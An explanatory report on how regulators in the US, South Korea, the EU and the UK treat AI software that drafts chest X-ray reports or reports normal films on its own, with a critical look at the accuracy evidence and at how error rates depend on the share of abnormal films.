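In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted Breakthrough Device Designation to Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority in its review, but does not permit sale. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company says the software is "for investigational use only" and has not been cleared or approved. It also says that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization, although two of Harrison.ai's four have.

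Harrison.ai announced that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test on 14 important findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed, so both missed the other 37%. This measure is useful because it shows how far the software's errors differ from the radiologist's. The announcement does not give the number of false findings in the drafts or the number of recovered findings that radiologists accepted.

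Aidoc's First Read received the same designation in June. The tool would draft text on more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The company acknowledged the problems of errors and automation bias in generated reports (Hall, 2026, *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

No company appears to have FDA authorization for software that both reads a chest X-ray and drafts the full report. The agency does clear tools that detect individual abnormalities, including some built on the same kind of large pretrained model. In September, it cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and marks the location of suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). This was a 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that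 its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A detection tool is easier to test than a report generator because it has a fixed list of outputs.

Some products on sale in the US combine such tools to produce draft reports. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes software that takes findings from AI models the radiology practice chooses and inserts them into each radiologist's templates. If none of those models reports a finding, the draft will omit it.

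In June 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved M4CXR, Deepnoid's generative model that drafts chest X-ray reports covering 41 types of normal and abnormal finding. Kim (2026) reports in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* that the evidence came from a retrospective trial at several hospitals, which compared the rates of incorrect diagnoses in the model's drafts and in radiologists' reports. The company found the drafts "not inferior" overall and separately for outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people attending health screening.

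Such a result means the software was not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. If radiologists made errors in 5% of reports and the margin were two percentage points, software with an error rate slightly under 7% could pass, given a large enough trial. Kim's article gives neither the margin nor the error rates. The trial compared drafts with finished reports, so it does not show how accurate the drafts are after a radiologist edits them.

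The ministry had prepared for such applications with guidance on generative medical devices from January 2025, listed in its slides (MFDS, 2025). The guidance covers the scope of such devices, risk management throughout a product's life and performance evaluation. By August 2026, Deepnoid had contracts to supply two university hospitals, according to mt.co.kr's *DeepNoid supplies chest X-ray AI 'M4CXR' to Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital* (2026).

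Korean specialists had taken a more cautious position seven months before the approval. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 thoracic radiologists to each try a different product, KARA-CXR, on 60 of their own cases. Based on this survey, the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology supported drafting tools only for health screening, with a radiologist validating each report, and opposed their standalone use in routine practice. In a blog post on the statement, *AI-based report generation*, jryoungw puts the accuracy at about 86% for screening and 60% to 69% in the other settings. Screening films are mostly normal, which may explain much of the difference. jryoungw adds that there is no agreed measure for validating a free-text report.

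### Reporting normal films without a radiologist

The best-known European precedent is Oxipit's software, which reports chest X-rays with "no abnormality" by itself. Nash and colleagues note that it was the first software of this kind to receive a CE mark, the certification needed for sale in the EU. The certificate is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, and does not cover describing disease, so films that the software does not judge normal still go to a radiologist.

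The evidence for such systems is extensive but uneven. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and calculated a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. Reliability looks different when measured by the number of missed cases instead of sensitivity. The last column here is based on the review's counts for five of the studies.

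| Setting | Films the software called normal | Abnormal films among them | Sensitivity | Abnormal per 1,000 called normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive examinations, Moscow | 315,491 | 290 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| General population, India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 66.7% | 1.0 |
| General hospital, Singapore | 5,989 | 299 | 97.6% | 50 |
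| Hospitals, Denmark | 130 | 10 | 99.1% | 77 |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal films, but only one in 1,000 of its normal reports was wrong, because 0.3% of the films were abnormal. Reporting every film as normal would have produced only three errors per 1,000 films. The Danish system caught 99.1% of abnormal films, yet 10 of its 130 normal reports were wrong, because nearly three-quarters of the films were abnormal. A safety standard therefore needs limits on both sensitivity and the error rate among released reports. These counts include abnormalities of every severity, so they don't measure serious errors alone.

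The evidence is weaker than Vasilev and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. Only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective, and five had a high risk of bias. The reviewers ran the larger prospective study themselves, in Moscow. It lists no false alarms and counts 45% of films as abnormal, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. One possible explanation is that the study assumed every film the software flagged was abnormal, which would inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

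High sensitivity also limits how much work the software can take over. Nash and colleagues cite systems with sensitivities above 99% that classified only 28% to 67% of normal films as normal. Radiologists would still have to read the other normal films, along with the abnormal ones the software flagged.

UK law does not allow autonomous reporting, because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. Nash and colleagues think that before this changes, regulators or professional bodies would have to define "normal", since studies disagree on whether it includes harmless chronic changes. Developers would have to test each system prospectively in every population it is meant for, and show that it is not inferior to the standards for human reporting. Someone would also have to decide whether the manufacturer or the hospital is liable for a missed cancer.

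A report that correctly calls an X-ray normal may still be inadequate. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray shows nothing. A system that processes only the image cannot recommend a scan based on the patient's history and symptoms.

After deployment, no radiologist would routinely see the films that the software had labeled normal, so Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random sample. The sample would have to be large to detect rare errors. If the software labeled 100 films a day as normal and radiologists re-read 5% of them, a hospital would need 600 days to check 3,000 films. Re-reading half would take only 60 days, but the software would then save radiologists only half as much work.
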